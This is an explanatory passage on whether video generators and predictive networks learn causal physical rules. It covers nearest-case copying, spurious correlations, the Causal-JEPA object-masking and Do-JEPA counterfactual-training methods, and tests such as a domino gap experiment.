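Mass is a special case because it can't be seen. The first frame stays the same, and only a number in the text changes, making the object between about 1.6 and 100 times heavier or lighter. A generator might handle heavy and light objects correctly in video and still fail this test because "50.0 kg" in a prompt has little influence on its output.

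Li and colleagues also wrote prompts that described the whole chain of events. Averaged over the generators, the share of questions about the events that an AI evaluator judged correct rose from 19.3% to 32.5%, while agreement on where and when things moved rose only from 4.3% to 6.7%. Because these prompts state the consequences, the improvement shows that generators are a little better at depicting consequences they are given than at working them out.

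The measures of motion come from Physics-IQ, an earlier test that compares generated footage with reference footage by where, when and how much things move. Li and colleagues changed its timing score to leave out moments when nothing moves in either video, because long still stretches would otherwise raise the score. A more basic limit is that comparison with a single reference video can't always show which causal rule a generator has learned. In the domino clips, a generator that had learned knocking and one that had learned shaking would match the reference equally well.

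### Imitating the nearest case

A network may also predict well because it continues each new clip the way the most similar training clip went on. Inside the range of the training videos, this can be almost impossible to distinguish from a rule. Suppose that a network has seen balls rolling at every hundredth of a metre per second from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. For any new speed within those ranges, the nearest training case is at most 0.005 metres per second away. The difference appears elsewhere:

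| True speed (m/s) | Rule: keep the same speed | Copy the nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.504 | 1.504 | 1.50 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A large error at 6 metres per second does not establish copying, because a good rule may also fail when the network's activations leave their usual range. The direction of the error is better evidence. If the network predicts that a ball moving at 2.4 metres per second will slow to 2.0 and one moving at 2.6 will speed up to 3.0, it is pulling new cases towards those it saw in training.

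Copying the outcomes of similar training cases works less well as scenes become more complicated. If the outcome depends only on speed, 50 evenly spaced training cases are enough for every possible speed to be within 1% of the range from one of them. If it also depends on size, angle and mass, the same coverage of all four variables requires 50⁴, or 6.25 million, cases. A fair test of whether a network has learned the rule therefore combines familiar values in new ways, much as Something-Else did with actions and objects.

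Which case is "nearest" also depends on which features most influence a network's predictions. Wang and colleagues trained generators on red and blue springs. Given a fast red mass, the generators often continued its motion at the slow speed usual for red, so the nearest case for those clips was the one closest in colour. Resani and Shi built a similar misleading correlation into a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. During training, irrelevant variables had a correlation of 0.95 with how the agent touched the block. When Resani and Shi reversed this correlation in the test, an ordinary predictor's error rose to 2.9 times its previous level.

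They tried to fix this by pairing each situation with a copy that differed only in the irrelevant variables, and penalizing the network for predicting different outcomes. In the two runs not used to choose the penalty's strength, this closed 72% and 85% of the gap between the familiar test and the reversed one. Error on familiar cases rose by about 4%. So the predictor could work without the misleading variables, but ordinary training had not discouraged it from using them.

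### Hiding objects

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tried to make a network rely on interactions between objects. A frozen encoder turns each frame of a CLEVRER video into seven "slots", lists of numbers that should each describe one object. During training, the program hides some objects after the first moment of the observed part of the clip, and the predictor has to work out what they did from the objects that remain. If a hidden ball changes course, the best clue may be a cube that suddenly starts to move.

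A second network then learns to answer CLEVRER's questions from the predicted motion. These are its per-question scores on the counterfactual questions, in percent, with slots from two different encoders:

| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

Both encoders show a large gain at their best setting, but that setting differs between them. The SAVi version does worse with four objects hidden than with none. Nam and colleagues suggest that hiding too much removes the clues the predictor needs.

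They also emphasize that the gain for VideoSAUR is much larger on counterfactual questions (21.1 points) than overall (6.6 points). Much of this difference could come from the scoring, which requires every option in a counterfactual question to be right. Accuracy on single counterfactual options rose by 9.1 points, from 79.5% to 88.7%. If a question has four options and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right rises from 0.795⁴ = 0.40 to 0.887⁴ = 0.62, a gain of 22 points. Descriptive questions have a single answer, so the scoring doesn't magnify improvements on them.

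Hiding an object doesn't change what happens to it. In the domino clips, a network that has to fill in a hidden B from A will learn that B falls whenever A does, and it will be right every time under both accounts. Nam and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause could make one object useful for predicting another without any interaction between them. By "causal" they mean that past states help predict later ones in a way that still holds when objects are hidden. The method may do well on CLEVRER because objects there affect each other only by colliding, with no common cause such as a shaking table. An object that helps predict another has therefore usually hit it, directly or through others.

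### Training on real alternatives

Resani and Shi's method, Do-JEPA, changes the event itself. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is the same, including the random numbers, so any difference between the outcomes is due to the action. The network has to predict that difference:

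Δz = z(action) − z(reference)

Here z stands for the features of the resulting scene. For the dominoes, the method would run each shake of the table twice, once with A and once without it. If the shaking makes B fall, B would fall both times, so Δz = 0 for B. If A knocks B over, B would fall only when A is present.

Resani and Shi trained control networks on the same pairs of outcomes, treated as unrelated clips, to check that any benefit came from the comparison and not from the extra footage. With a pretrained network and images of the block-pushing task, training on differences lowered the error in the predicted effect by 28.4%. On new pairs with more natural actions, the improvement was 11.2%. But in the new pairs where the block moved, the predicted effect on its position was 3% worse than the control's. When they also trained on natural sequences of actions, it was 13.5% better. The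 network evidently learned the effects of the kinds of action in its training data.

In another simulation, a robot finger pushes a block whose mass and friction can change. Training on differences from scratch lowered the error in predicted effects by about 20% under new physics, but raised the error of ordinary predictions by more than 50%. Applying the method only after a network had finished training still lowered the error in effects by 13%, and changed ordinary error by between −4% and +2%. Resani and Shi had to rebuild this benchmark after finding that their sampling method made it possible to predict whether the block would move from cues unrelated to pushing.

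A network could predict effects well without locating them correctly. In a small artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, the network had to choose which variable each action acted on. It chose an irrelevant variable in every test case, even when trained on differences, because later stages of the network could move the effect where it was needed. When Resani and Shi also trained it on which variable had changed first, it picked the right object 99.95% of the time.

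The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. Repeated real trials, such as filmed domino falls, always differ slightly, so one would need many of them, with the interventions assigned at random, to average out the differences. Resani and Shi don't claim that the method identifies the mechanism behind an effect.

### Absent or unused

When a video generator shows a chain of dominoes continuing to fall across a gap, it may never have learned that a domino has to be hit to fall. It may also have learned this rule but generated the video based on something else, such as the overall look of a domino course. A missing rule needs new training data, but a better prompt or a small edit might be enough if the model has the rule and doesn't use it.

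Evidence from inside generators gives some support to the second reading. Probes can read speed and even the strength of gravity from the generators' activations, and edits to the spring generators corrected the motion in most of the clips they had got wrong. However, speed and gravity are quantities, while the failure in the domino scene concerns how one event depends on another. A network could encode the exact position of every domino without encoding that the fifth falls only if the fourth reaches it. The spring edits also relied on runs in which the generator had already produced the right motion, and no such run exists for a scene it always gets wrong.

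The generated cascades don't clearly support either reading, because most of them had other errors first. Li and colleagues examined 90 videos and recorded where each first departed from the simulator. In 84.4%, the first error was either an inconsistent scene (balls multiplied, ramps bent, objects vanished) or the absence of a required event. In the other 15.6%, the first error was in the causal path, the order of events or the outcome. A video in which one ball turns into several offers little evidence of what the generator has learned about collisions. But some events may be missing because the generator has no rule that would produce them.

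Simpler scenes would be a better test. A researcher could use three dominoes, keep only videos in which all three stay intact, and vary the gap between the second and the third. If the third falls equally often at every gap, the rule is either absent or unused. The researcher could then use scenes with other objects, such as books, to compute an edit that makes the chain stop at wide gaps, and apply that edit to the dominoes. If it stopped the chain at wide gaps but not at narrow ones, the dependence on distance must have been in the network already, because a general push towards "stop" would have stopped the chain at both. Failing to find such an edit would be weak evidence that the rule is absent, because edits often fail for other reasons.

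The amount of further training a generator needs is also evidence of whether it has already learned a causal rule. Suppose researchers train a pretrained generator and a copy with random weights on clips of domino chains with one domino removed. They should start the comparison only once both can draw dominoes equally well, because otherwise the pretrained generator would learn faster just from being better at drawing them. If the pretrained generator then needed twenty clips to learn to stop the chain at the gap and the copy needed thousands, the pretrained one had probably learned most of the rule already. If both needed thousands, it had learned little from its earlier training about what makes a domino fall.
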